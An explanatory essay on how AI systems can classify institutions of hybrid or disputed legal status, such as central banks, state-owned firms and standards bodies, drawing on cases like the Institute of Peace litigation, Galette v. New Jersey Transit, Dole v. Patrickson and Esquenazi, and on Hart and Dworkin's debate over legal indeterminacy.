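# How AI systems should classify institutions whose legal status is hybrid or disputed

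## What hybrid institutions are and why their status matters to AI systems

A hybrid institution has some legal features of a government body and some of a private organization. The main examples are central banks, state-owned firms and standards organizations. A central bank may set a country's interest rates even though it has private shareholders. A steel company owned by foreign investors may need a president's consent to move its head office. The legal status of such an institution, meaning the category it falls in (public body, state agency, private company and so on), is often uncertain. This matters because many rules apply only to public bodies or only to private ones. An AI system faces this uncertainty when it has to tell a user what an institution is, fill in a data field about one, or work out whether a rule forbids some action.

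### Four features that usually go together

Four features usually separate public institutions from private ones: legal form, ownership, control and function. Legal form is the type of body the founders set up, such as a ministry or agency on the public side, or a company, foundation or association on the private side. Ownership is who holds the shares or assets. Control is who appoints the people in charge and who can overrule them. Function is the work the body does, such as issuing currency or selling bread. A finance ministry is governmental on all four features and a bakery on none, so both are easy to classify. Hybrids are harder to classify because they are governmental on some features and private on others.

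The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The St. Louis Fed says in *Who Owns the Federal Reserve Banks?* that the system is "both" private and public. The Board is an independent government agency, whereas the Reserve Banks have the form of private corporations, and member commercial banks own their stock. Member banks may not sell the stock or pledge it for a loan, and it does not give them the control that shareholders in a for-profit company would expect. They do elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors, so control is not wholly governmental. The Reserve Banks' function is less ambiguous than their legal form, ownership or control, since Congress established them as the operating arms of the central banking system. Congress can also change the system's responsibilities by statute, which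 is why the Federal Reserve, in its *Current FAQs*, prefers the phrase "independent within the government" to "independent of government".

A state-owned firm is a company that a state owns or controls, and the rule being applied sets how much ownership or control is required. A state can be a company's largest shareholder and still have little control over it. In August 2025, the chipmaker Intel announced that the US government would buy 9.9 percent of its common stock for $8.9 billion. The purchase made the government Intel's largest single shareholder, as Klaassen (2026) notes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*. But the holding is passive under the terms of the deal. The government has no seat on the board and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

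The U.S. government owns almost none of U.S. Steel but has a good deal of control over it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, the government received one "golden share". According to press reports summarized by the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell the share and gets no economic benefit from it, but the share carries "extraordinary governance rights". S&P Global reported that, under the certificate of incorporation, the company may not change its name, move its headquarters or reduce its capital investments without the written consent of President Trump or a designee. In a November letter, Trump (2025) wrote that the share gives the President "the ability to oversee U.S. Steel's activities".

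Formal rights may also understate a government's influence. Board papers from a shareholder lawsuit over the Intel deal suggest that the directors felt they had little choice. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer had warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The government had leverage because it had not yet paid grants it had promised Intel. The full meeting notes remain under seal, and the papers concern how Washington got its shares, not what it has done with them since. The papers are therefore weak evidence that the government runs Intel, but better evidence that the extent of state influence can't be judged from a list of shareholder rights.

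Standards organizations, which develop or oversee agreed technical specifications for products and processes, raise the question differently because typically nobody owns them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) gives its legal status as a private, not-for-profit organization. It accredits the organizations that write standards and approves the results as American National Standards. Three government agencies joined five private-sector organizations in founding it in 1918, according to *U.S. Standards System*, a page on StandardsPortal.org, and government agencies are still among its members. A memorandum between ANSI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, sets out each body's role in standardization, and ANSI reports that many government agencies have relied on its process. ANSI is therefore private in form, but control is at least partly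 shared with government, and some other countries give the job of coordinating the national standards system to a government office.

### Hundreds of bodies and no settled definition

The number of hybrid institutions depends on what one counts as a hybrid. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Quasi Government* (2011), a report for the US Congress, put the number associated with the federal government alone in the hundreds. These included 39 research centers that private organizations ran to meet federal needs, 86 nonprofit corporations attached to veterans' medical centers, 18 boards promoting farm commodities such as pork and milk, and nearly 100 patriotic, charitable and similar organizations with a charter from Congress. These four categories total about 240, or about 140 without the chartered organizations, whose charters the Service considered mostly honorific.

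The Service wrote that "basic definitional issues resist resolution." The only characteristic it found common to all its examples is that none is an "agency" as defined in Title 5 of the US Code, the part of federal law on government organization and employees. The Service considered separating government bodies that have private attributes (such as the Legal Services Corporation) from private bodies that have governmental ones (such as the Red Cross), but it preferred to arrange hybrids along a line, from those closest to the executive branch to those furthest away. It warned that any categories here are artificial and that observers tend to impose them after the fact.

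A definition is hard to find partly because Congress creates these bodies one at a time. It has no fixed criteria for creating a government-sponsored enterprise, a type of lender that includes Fannie Mae, and it sets out the attributes of each in a separate statute. In other cases the ambiguity is deliberate, so better information would not resolve it. When the United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to the People's Republic of China in 1979, Congress provided for the American Institute in Taiwan, a private nonprofit corporation under the laws of the District of Columbia. The Institute does much of what an embassy does without being one. Most of its employees are Foreign Service officers whom the State Department has formally "separated" during their posting, but who remain entitled to government benefits.

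The Service's report is fifteen years old and barely covers direct stakes in ordinary companies, which Washington has since taken in large numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, counted thirty deals involving direct ownership, worth $26.7 billion, between January 2025 and mid-2026 (*Washington's Growing Portfolio*). By October the portfolio had reached 40, according to DeHaven's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (2026). Few of these companies would have seemed hybrid two years earlier.

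### Rules that depend on status

An institution's legal status matters outside universities because many rules depend on it. A status-dependent rule is one whose application depends on an institution's status, and some very ordinary rules are of this kind.

An institution's legal status affects whether and how an injured person can sue it. A customer who slips on a shop's wet floor can sue the shop, but someone who slips in a federal office building can sue the United States only because Congress has consented to such claims, and must follow the procedure Congress set. With a hybrid, the injured person may not know which route to take. For example, Congress transferred the Defense Department's Civilian Marksmanship Program to a new body, the Corporation for the Promotion of Rifle Practice and Firearms Safety. It declared the body a private corporation, not a "department, agency, or instrumentality"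 of the government. (An instrumentality is, roughly, a body through which a government acts, though different laws define it differently.) Yet if the corporation dissolves, the proceeds from its assets go to the US Treasury. The Congressional Research Service noted that whether Congress can make such a body private by declaring it so has been a matter of debate and of judicial opinion.

Gifts are another case. Government employees in the United States generally may not accept money or presents from private sources. The Henry M. Jackson Foundation, which supports medical research in the armed forces, has said it is needed because it can accept private contributions that military doctors cannot. Congress declared in the founding statute that the foundation is not an agency or instrumentality of the government for any purpose. It also gave four of the nine board seats to sitting members of Congress.

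The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, but not from an ordinary private company. The National Endowment for Democracy, which funds political and civic groups abroad, is by statute a private nonprofit corporation and not an agency of the United States, yet it must comply with the Act. Inferring from its private status that the public has no right to see its records would be reasonable but wrong, because legal status is often purpose-relative, holding for one rule and not for another. Congress can also limit disclosure. The National Ski Patrol must send Congress an annual report, but its charter forbids the report's public printing.

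### Three situations in which an AI system has to classify

The simplest case is a user asking an assistant whether the Federal Reserve is private. People have been asking this for years. Jackson answered a question about the Fed's ownership for FactCheck.org, and the Federal Reserve itself concedes that the corporate form of the Reserve Banks may confuse people about "ownership". An assistant that replies "private" describes the Reserve Banks' stock but leaves out the Board of Governors. If it replies "public", it contradicts the St. Louis Fed, which holds that the Reserve Banks "are not a part of the federal government". The right answer depends on why the user asked. "Both" is accurate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether commercial banks can steer interest rates or whether Congress could change the system.

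Sources also make classification harder for an assistant. The Congressional Research Service observed that a hybrid may benefit from claiming private or governmental status, and the choice can depend on which rule is at issue. An institution's own website is likely to be the first page an assistant finds, but it is a poor source for the institution's legal status because a sentence copied from it may be one party's position in a dispute.

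A second situation involves no conversation. Many organizations keep databases of companies and public bodies, and a pipeline (a program that processes records in bulk) may use a language model to fill in a column such as "state-owned: yes or no". That column can't adequately describe both Intel and U.S. Steel. If the designer meant share ownership, U.S. Steel gets a "no", although the President can veto what CFR's *How the Government Invests* calls "major business decisions". If the designer meant control, Intel probably gets a "no", although the government is its largest shareholder. Either labeling is defensible, but it causes harm when an analyst who never saw the designer's definition filters the table to find, say, every firm over which Washington has a veto.

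There is also no official list to check the column against. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reported that no consolidated ledger existed, so anyone building such a table has to rely on private trackers. Their totals are hard to compare because the Council on Foreign Relations counts deals, Klaassen counts companies, and the counts date from different months. Adding a third value, such as "other" or "mixed", would flag the awkward cases but would not show whether a body can receive a gift or must release a document. The National Archives used a similar category, "Quasi-Official Agencies", in the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of federal bodies. The Congressional Research Service called this "something of a 'catchall' designation" for entities that the compilers could not comfortably place elsewhere. The 2009–2010 edition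 listed four, including the Smithsonian Institution, but no longer included Amtrak, the passenger railroad, which had carried the label in earlier years. Without a date, such a label may be wrong by the next edition.

The stakes are highest when an AI system works as an agent, sending messages or making payments itself. Suppose a medical-device company has an agent that handles its sponsorships, under a policy that forbids gifts to government employees. A manager tells the agent to cover the travel costs of a researcher on a project that the Jackson Foundation administers. The agent looks up the foundation, finds the statute, records "private" and pays. But the foundation's work brings together private medical staff and federal military staff, and if this researcher is an army doctor, the money has gone to a government employee. Labeling the foundation "public" would cause a different error,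 because the agent would then refuse to make an ordinary donation to the foundation itself, which exists partly to receive donations. In both cases the agent classifies the institution named in the instruction, but the policy depends on who ends up with the money.

Users can read and object to a classification an AI system gives in conversation, but they may never see one that an agent acts on. Suppose a journalist's agent decides that the National Endowment for Democracy is private and therefore files no records request. The journalist has no refusal to appeal and does not learn that the Endowment would have had to respond.

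## Unknown, borderline and disputed status

When an AI system cannot classify a hybrid institution, it tends to answer that the status is unclear, which can mean unknown, borderline or disputed. Status is unknown when a fact is missing. For example, a state may never have disclosed the shares it holds in a mining company through an intermediary. Status is borderline when the facts are known but the category has no sharp boundary, so people who agree about a company's owners, board and work still hesitate over what to call it. Status is disputed when competent authorities have reached opposite conclusions, as two courts may about the same institution.

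Unknown, borderline and disputed status each call for a different response. If status is unknown because a shareholding is undisclosed, the system should look for the shareholding and, if it can't find it, tell the user which record would settle the question. If a company is borderline, the system needs a definition, which it can take from the rule or ask the user for, because no further fact would settle the classification. If authorities disagree, the system should report who decided what, on what date, and whether the decision is in force. A system that mistakes a borderline case for an unknown one may search company registers indefinitely. It may also pick its own definition when a court has already ruled, if it treats a disputed case as borderline.

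A missing fact matters only if it could change the classification. If a state is known to hold between 30 and 45 percent of a company, a rule that covers state holdings above 25 percent applies to the company, and a rule that requires a majority does not. The company's status is unknown only under a rule whose threshold lies within that range, such as 40 percent. An AI system can often give a definite answer from incomplete data by comparing the range with the threshold.

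### One percentage point at a time

Suppose 101 companies are identical except that the state's share rises one percentage point at a time, from 0 to 100 percent, and small private investors own the rest. The company at 0 percent is plainly not state-owned, and the company at 100 percent plainly is. A single point hardly seems enough to turn a private company into a state-owned one. But if a single point never makes the difference, the company at 1 percent is private because the company at 0 is, the company at 2 percent is private because the company at 1 is, and so on, until the company that the state owns outright is private too.

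Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. The conclusion is false and the claim about the company at 0 percent is true, so the claim that one percentage point never matters must be false, yet nobody can say at which percentage it fails. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that an exact boundary exists but people cannot know where it is. On that view, a borderline company is one whose status is unknown. Even so, no register or witness could supply the missing fact, so an AI system would still have no reason to look for it.

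A fixed threshold settles a company's classification by stipulation. Suppose a rule counts a company as state-owned if the state holds more than 50 percent of its shares. Every company then has a status, two officials who apply the rule will agree, and investors can work out in advance how a company will be classified. A program can also apply the rule to fill in a database column without any judgment. People can accept the rule without believing that companies at 50 and 51 percent differ in some deep way, just as they can accept 18 as the age of adulthood without believing that people mature overnight.

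Whether 50 percent is the right threshold for state ownership depends on the purpose of the rule. Holding most of the votes usually lets a shareholder choose the board, so 50 percent suits a rule about who runs a company. For a rule about officials who might favor a firm in which the state has money at stake, 20 percent or even 5 might be better. A company in which the state holds 30 percent could then be state-owned under one rule and private under the other, with no disagreement about the facts.

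The 101 companies also differ in only one respect, unlike real companies. A state with 40 percent of the votes may win every ballot if the other shareholders are scattered and seldom vote, and a state may own 60 percent of the shares but have no say because its shares carry no votes. A 50 percent rule can therefore be applied correctly and still miss the influence its drafters cared about. For example, it classifies both Intel and U.S. Steel as private, although the President's golden share in U.S. Steel carries a veto over moving the head office.

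Counting the shares can be difficult too. If a state owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a mine, multiplication gives the state 36 percent of the mine. But the state controls the holding company, and the holding company controls the mine, so one could equally credit the state with the full 60 percent. The two methods give opposite answers under a 50 percent rule. The rule also doesn't define "the state" or "holds", so someone must decide whether to count shares owned by a public pension fund or a state university. And it gives governments a reason to stop just short of the threshold, so a holding of 49.9 percent deserves a closer look than one of 35 percent. Legal tests that weigh several factors catch more of these cases, but their results are less predictable.

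### The United States Institute of Peace

Congress created the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit to promote the peaceful resolution of conflicts. The President appoints twelve of its fifteen board members, with the Senate's consent, and may remove them only on conditions that Congress set. The other three are the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the president of the National Defense University. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Institute to cut its work to the legal minimum, and on March 14 he dismissed the appointed members without invoking those conditions. The remaining three replaced the Institute's president and transferred its headquarters to the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. This account comes from *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), an order of the D.C. Circuit, the federal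 appeals court in Washington. Kenneth Jackson is the foreign aid official whom the administration installed as acting president.

Five of the dismissed members sued. Their case depended on the Institute's status because the President can generally remove executive branch officers at will. If the Institute belonged to that branch, Congress's limits on removal might be unconstitutional; otherwise, the dismissals were probably illegal.

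Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court at first declined to decide. On March 19, the day after the board members sued, she refused them an emergency order because the Institute's position made the lawfulness of the dismissals "too difficult to determine on the present record". Her order, in the docket for *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, listed features on each side. Congress had called the Institute an independent nonprofit corporation, and for most purposes its staff were not federal employees. Yet the President chose its leaders, two Cabinet members sat on its board, it gave out grants from public funds, and it accepted that the Freedom of Information Act applied to it. The difficulty was partly that the plaintiffs' motion had not addressed the main Supreme Court precedents on removal.

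Two months later, after full briefing, Howell (2025) ruled for the plaintiffs in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. She found some merit in both sides' arguments but thought that each went too far, and she described the Institute as neither a traditional executive agency nor an entirely private nonprofit. She held that it was not part of the executive branch, so the takeover was unlawful and the new leaders' actions were void. She did not say that the Institute is private, and the appeals court cited her opinion for the point that it "is part of the federal government for constitutional separation-of-powers purposes".

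On June 27, 2025, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel granted a stay, which suspends a judgment while an appeal is under way. The panel accepted that the Institute was part of the government, relying on an earlier case under which a corporation qualifies if the government creates it by special law, for governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The panel disagreed with Howell about whether the Institute exercises "substantial executive power". Howell had compared the Institute's work to gathering and sharing information. The judges concluded that brokering peace abroad is plainly an executive function, and pointed to the Institute's meetings with Palestinian and Israeli intermediaries about Gaza, a Philippine request for discreet help with a ceasefire, and informal talks with the Armenian and Azerbaijani embassies.

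The two courts agreed on what the Institute does, since those examples came from declarations that the plaintiffs themselves had filed. The test for being part of the government has at least one clear criterion, the number of directors whom the President appoints, but "executive power" has nothing as easy to check. Informal mediation by a body with "United States" in its name falls somewhere between a university seminar and a diplomatic mission, and this borderline case became a disputed one when courts had to rule on it and reached opposite conclusions.

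The rulings also differ in weight. Howell gave a final judgment, whereas the panel found only that the government was likely to win, after also weighing the harm to each side and the public interest. But the stay comes from a higher court and is the order in force. On July 24, 2025, the full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider it. In September the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerns the President's power to dismiss a Federal Trade Commission member. The plaintiffs then asked the court to lift part of the stay. According to Clearinghouse, they argued that the hold had changed the circumstances and threatened irreparable harm to the Institute's assets. A different D.C. Circuit panel refused in November, finding no relevant change in circumstances. The following month, according to AP's *Trump is fighting the Institute of Peace in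 court*, the administration renamed the Institute after Trump and put the new name on the building.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling badly weakens any argument that the Institute is an executive agency with a protected board. It does not by itself classify the Institute, but the plaintiffs now have to rely more on the argument that the Institute lies outside the executive branch.

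*Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building* (Fayaz, 2026) reports that the Institute's ousted leaders asked in September 2026 for an order against carving Trump's name permanently into the headquarters. The appeals court barred the carving on September 30 but left the 2025 stay in place, according to *The Court Blocked the Carving* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage and therefore weaker evidence than the order itself. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that the court heard argument on November 17 over the removal of members of two obscure government boards. Its decision should help show how far *Slaughter* reaches.

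A model asked about the Institute today can therefore specify where the courts disagree. Both courts placed it within the federal government, but they divided over whether it exercises executive power. The administration has had control under an interim order since June 2025. Dates are essential because a model with news only up to early June 2025 would report that the administration had lost. The model also cannot rely on the Institute's own account of its status, since the ousted leaders and the administration's appointees both claim to speak for it.

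### Whether a disputed question has a right answer

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether two courts can disagree without either being mistaken.

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that there is sometimes no right legal answer to whether a rule covers a case. Laws have to use general words, which have clear cases, on which competent speakers agree, and doubtful ones, on which they do not. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". Lawmakers cannot remove it by drafting more carefully, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Hart also held that law consists of what recognized sources, such as statutes and precedents, lay down. If those sources do not settle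 a doubtful case, neither does the law, and a judge who decides it uses discretion and makes new law.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller objected that we cannot identify a word's clear cases without considering the purpose of the rule. If veterans mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial, it is an ordinary vehicle, yet it is doubtful that a ban on vehicles in the park covers it. This undermines the idea that meaning alone settles the easy cases, but there can still be cases in which the purpose is itself unclear. Another objection is that judicial discretion seems unfair to the losing party, who is held liable for breaking a rule that the judge has only just made. Hart replied that in a truly unsettled case neither side had a settled rule to rely on.

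Ronald Dworkin argued, against Hart, that law includes principles as well as rules, such as the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. A New York court relied on that principle in 1889 when it refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, although the statute on wills made no such exception. In Dworkin's view, judges must therefore look for the interpretation that best fits past decisions and best justifies them morally. He thought two interpretations will almost never tie in a developed legal system with many statutes and precedents, so one side in a hard case nearly always has the better claim, and that is the right answer even if nobody can prove it. This applies even when a statute is vague, because principles can settle how courts should read it.

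Critics doubt that there is a single best interpretation of the law. John Finnis pointed out that moral merit and fit with precedent are different scales, so asking for the interpretation that does best on both is like asking for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic. Scholars in the critical legal studies movement went further and treated legal outcomes as products of politics and power. Dworkin's best reply was that people often confuse uncertainty with indeterminacy. Someone who cannot tell which side is right should say "I don't know", because "there is no right answer" is a further claim about the law that needs its own argument.

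Which of these views is right affects what a model should report. Suppose a model puts the probability that the Institute belongs to the executive branch at 70 percent. If Hart is right and the law leaves the matter open, there is not yet a legal answer for that number to describe. The model should report that the law is unsettled and, if asked, forecast how the court will rule. On Dworkin's view, the number can express confidence in a legal answer that already exists, and this can differ from the forecast. For example, a model could put the probability that the Institute is outside the executive branch at 60 percent, but the probability that the courts will agree at only 20 percent. Hart would say that a final ruling settles the open question by making law, whereas Dworkin would say that the ruling could bind everyone and still be mistaken.

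A model can forecast what a court will do without taking sides between Hart and Dworkin, since both views allow such forecasts. It should label the forecast as a prediction. "Unsettled" is safer than "no right answer", which commits the model to one side of a philosophical dispute that users probably did not ask about.

### Outcomes nobody can know

Other questions about a legal case have no available answer because events prevented the outcome from happening. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) introduced the term "label indeterminacy" to the study of legal AI. A label is the answer attached to an example in a model's training data, and it is indeterminate when someone's intervention has made the true answer impossible to observe. For example, nobody can learn whether a defendant who was denied bail would have returned for trial, or who would have won a lawsuit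 that two companies settled.

The paper distinguishes this from legal indeterminacy, in which the rules themselves fail to settle the matter. The Institute's case has examples of both. Each side had filed its main brief in the appeals court by September 25, 2025, and four days later the court put the case on hold. Nobody can know how the judges would have ruled that autumn under the law as it then stood, because they never ruled and *Slaughter* has since changed the law. Whether the law of 2025 settled the Institute's status is a separate question, on which Hart and Dworkin would differ. An undisclosed shareholding is different again, because the shares exist and somebody could still disclose them.

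To show that label indeterminacy affects models, Steging and Zbiegień trained a language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a breach of the right to a fair trial. Seven-judge Chambers decide most of the Court's cases, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17 judges, whose decisions are final. The researchers treated Grand Chamber decisions as correct, which left only 191 cases with firm labels. The 5,902 Chamber cases were indeterminate because the Grand Chamber might have decided any of them differently. The researchers compared nine ways of handling these cases, including accepting the Chamber's result, leaving the cases out, using the average of the seven judges' votes, and keeping only unanimous decisions.

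The choice of method had a large effect on some predictions. For one case, the average predicted score for a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on how the researchers had labeled the training data, and they found nothing unusual in the case to explain it. On later Grand Chamber cases, the usual practice of accepting the Chamber's results scored about –5, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Training on Grand Chamber cases alone scored about 19. But the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases, and the scores varied widely between training runs, so the experiment is poor evidence about which method is best. It is much better evidence that a developer who picks a method without saying so may be deciding what the model will predict.

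The same problem arises with data about hybrid institutions. Clearinghouse codes the winner of the Institute's case as "Plaintiff OR Mixed" and lists an injunction among the relief granted, although the appeals court has suspended that injunction. The coding fairly records what the district court did, but a model trained on the winner field alone would learn that the Institute's board had won and might classify similar bodies as outside the executive branch. A dataset can avoid this by storing each ruling separately, with the court, the date and whether the order is in force, so that later rulings don't overwrite earlier ones.

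## The legal tests, applied to state-owned firms

Courts must decide borderline cases when one side sues the other, so they apply legal tests, which are sets of criteria for deciding status under a particular rule. The tests for state-owned firms fall into four groups, depending on whether they give the most weight to legal form, ownership, control or function, though several combine two of these. Legislators and judges devised the tests for different purposes, such as protecting a state's treasury or deterring bribes, so the same firm can count as governmental under some and private under others.

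### Form: New Jersey Transit

The leading recent authority on legal form is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* (2026), a unanimous opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. In 2017 a New Jersey Transit bus hit Jeffrey Colt as he crossed a street in Manhattan. The next year another of the company's buses hit a car in Philadelphia and injured a passenger, Cedric Galette. Each man sued in his home state. New Jersey Transit replied that it was an "arm" of New Jersey and therefore shared the state's sovereign immunity, which stops people from suing a state without its consent in another state's courts. The immunity does not extend to legally independent bodies that a state creates.

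New Jersey's legislature founded the company in 1979, after subsidies to private bus and rail operators had failed to produce a coherent service. Each side can cite the founding statute. It calls the company an "instrumentality of the State exercising public and essential governmental functions" and lets the governor veto anything the board does. But it also makes the company a "body corporate and politic" that can sue, be sued, own property and sign contracts, and it provides that the company's debts are not the state's.

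The highest courts of New York and Pennsylvania applied different tests to these facts and reached opposite conclusions. New York's Court of Appeals considered three factors: how the state defines the company and its functions, whether the state can direct it, and how a judgment against it would affect the state. It held that the company was not an arm of New Jersey, so Colt's suit could proceed. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court used six factors, including the state's powers of appointment and veto, its share of the funding, and whether governments normally do this kind of work. It held that the company was an arm of New Jersey and dismissed Galette's suit. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Recalibrates Sovereign Immunity for State-Created Entities* (2026), lower courts had developed many such lists because a 1977 Supreme Court decision named relevant considerations without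 ranking them.

Sotomayor ranked the factors. A court first considers whether the state set the body up as a separate legal person. The clearest evidence is that the body is a corporation with the usual powers to sue and be sued, hold property, make contracts and incur debt. The court then considers whether the law obliges the state to pay when the body loses a lawsuit. If it does, the body is more likely to be an arm of the state, but an expectation that the state would help out counts for little. Finally, the court may cautiously consider how far the state controls the body. Control is weak evidence because a state can reshape or abolish anything it creates, including cities and counties, which are not arms of the state.

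New Jersey Transit is a corporation with all the usual powers, and it conceded that the state is not formally liable for its debts. The state's substantial control over it did not change the result. Besides the veto, the governor can appoint and remove board members (eight of the thirteen only for cause), and the state's transportation commissioner chairs the board. The Court had never before extended a state's immunity to a corporation that had to pay its own judgments, even when the state was the sole shareholder, as it was of some nineteenth-century banks.

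The Court did not treat the label "instrumentality" as decisive, for three reasons. First, the word lacks the settled legal history of the corporate form, and in an earlier decision a court had considered whether a "state instrumentality" could claim immunity, which would have been pointless if all of them could. Second, two other New Jersey statutes exclude bodies that can sue and be sued from their definitions of the "State". Third, the legislature had used "body corporate" alongside "instrumentality", so a court that deferred to the state's own label would first have to choose between the two. Twenty-three states had urged the Court to defer to a state's own label for the sake of predictability. An AI system that relied on the governmental label in the founding statute would have got the case wrong.

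The justices also gave little weight to subsidies and public purpose. Over 35 years New Jersey had paid between 15 and 46 percent of the company's operating budget, but the company offered no meaningful way to decide how large a subsidy was enough. Its public purpose counted for little because private companies used to run the same buses.

This approach can treat a company as independent even if a governor has the power to veto all its decisions. Sotomayor defended it partly by arguing that formal and informal control are hard to weigh. She also argued that a state often incorporates a body to avoid liability for its debts, and should then accept the disadvantages of separation too. Her second argument is stronger, because courts do weigh control in other fields, including bribery law.

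The ruling governs only immunity under the US Constitution, not the immunity that a state grants under its own law, as the National Law Review points out. Other considerations may apply to bodies that are not corporations or that two states share. New Jersey Transit had supported Galette's request for review, although it had won in Pennsylvania, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* (2026). The Court affirmed New York's judgment, reversed Pennsylvania's and sent both cases back.

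### Ownership: the majority-share rule

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives foreign states immunity in American courts, with exceptions. The Act extends this immunity to an "agency or instrumentality" of a foreign state and, unlike the New Jersey statute, defines the term. According to the official text on govinfo, the body must be a separate legal person that is neither American nor created under a third country's law. It must also be either an "organ" of the foreign state or a body in which the state owns a majority of the shares or other ownership interest.

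In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only shares the state itself owns count when deciding whether a firm is state-owned. Farm workers from four Latin American countries had sued Dole over a pesticide, and Dole brought two Israeli chemical firms into the case. The firms tried to move it to federal court, as an instrumentality of a foreign state may. Israel had once owned them indirectly, through a parent company and a chain of majority-owned subsidiaries, so the Court ruled that neither firm qualified.

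This settles, for this Act, how to count shares held through a holding company. In the earlier example of the mine, the state's holding is zero, not 36 or 60 percent. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that a company and its shareholders are legally distinct, and that Congress writes "direct or indirect" into a statute when it wants indirect ownership to count. Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed on this point and would have counted ownership through a chain of companies.

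Under the ruling, Israel's considerable control over the firms was also irrelevant, because Congress had made majority ownership the criterion. Status depends on who owns the shares when someone files the suit, not when the alleged wrong occurred. A database of such classifications therefore needs to record how each shareholding has changed over time, as well as its current size.

The rule is easy to apply, but its results can look odd. In *Filler v. Hanvit Bank* (2004), two Korean banks claimed immunity from investors who accused them of helping a software company commit fraud. South Korea's deposit insurer, a government body, owned 80 percent of one bank directly and all of the other through a holding company. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that the insurer was an organ of the state. But an organ is part of the state, not the state itself, so the insurer's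 shares did not make the banks instrumentalities.

A body that fails the share test, such as a firm in which the state owns just under 50 percent, may still qualify as an organ. There is no fixed test, but the same court listed five relevant factors: whether the state created the body for a national purpose, actively supervises it, requires it to hire public employees and pays their salaries, has given it exclusive rights, and treats it as governmental under its own law.

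A share-ownership test cannot classify a body that has no shares. In 2022 a lawyer asked the Federal Trade Commission whether a foreign pension corporation was a government agency, which would affect how US merger-notification rules applied to it. A foreign legislature had created the corporation to manage public employees' pensions, but it had no share capital and, under its founding law, was not a government agency. The staff's entire answer, published by the FTC (2022), was "We do not agree; in our view, Corporation A is an entity." Such informal views do not bind the Commission, and this one gives no reasoning that could be applied to other cases.

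### Control and function: Haiti's telephone company

American bribery law also uses the word "instrumentality", but does not define it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids bribing foreign officials, including anyone who works for an instrumentality of a foreign government. US authorities now use the definition from the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Esquenazi* (2014).

Joel Esquenazi and Carlos Rodriguez owned a Florida company that bought phone time from Teleco, Haiti's telephone company, and resold it. By October 2001 their company owed Teleco over $400,000. A Teleco manager agreed to reduce the bills in return for half the savings, and their company disguised the payments as consulting fees. A jury convicted both owners, who argued on appeal that Teleco was not an instrumentality of Haiti.

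The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that an instrumentality is a body that a foreign government controls and that performs "a function the controlling government treats as its own". To assess control, a court considers:

- how the government formally designates the body;
- whether the government has a majority interest;
- whether it can hire and fire the people in charge;
- whether profits go to the treasury, and whether the treasury covers losses;
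- how long all this has been so.

To assess function, it considers:

- whether the body has a monopoly;
- whether the government subsidizes its services;
- whether it serves the public at large;
- whether the public and the government generally see its work as governmental.

Neither list is exhaustive, and the court did not say how much weight each factor should carry. Teleco was an easy case because it had held a monopoly since 1968, the central bank owned 97 percent of it, and Haiti's president appointed the whole board.

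The defendants wanted to limit the term to bodies that perform traditional, core functions of government. The judges refused, partly because the United States had promised in an international convention to outlaw bribes to officials of public enterprises. Ideas about the proper work of government also vary between countries, so the judges looked at how the foreign government treats the work. An American court therefore need not decide whether telephone service is inherently a state matter, which largely avoids the problem that led Sotomayor to set function aside.

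Examining how a government treats a firm is different from accepting what it says about the firm. Days after the verdict, the American prosecutors received a declaration in which Haiti's prime minister denied that Teleco was, or ever had been, a state enterprise. In a later declaration, he explained that he had meant only that no law specifically designated Teleco as a public institution, and he described its public features. The trial judge refused to order a new trial, and the appeals court upheld the convictions. An AI system that retrieved only the first declaration would have misclassified Teleco despite relying on an authoritative source.

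In *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice advises that a firm is unlikely to be an instrumentality if the government does not own or control a majority of its shares, but it describes an exception. Malaysia's finance ministry owned 43 percent of a telecommunications company. As a "special shareholder", the ministry could veto any major expenditure and controlled important operational decisions, and most of the company's senior officers were political appointees. The Department treated the company as an instrumentality, and three subsidiaries of a French company were convicted of bribing the telecommunications company's employees.

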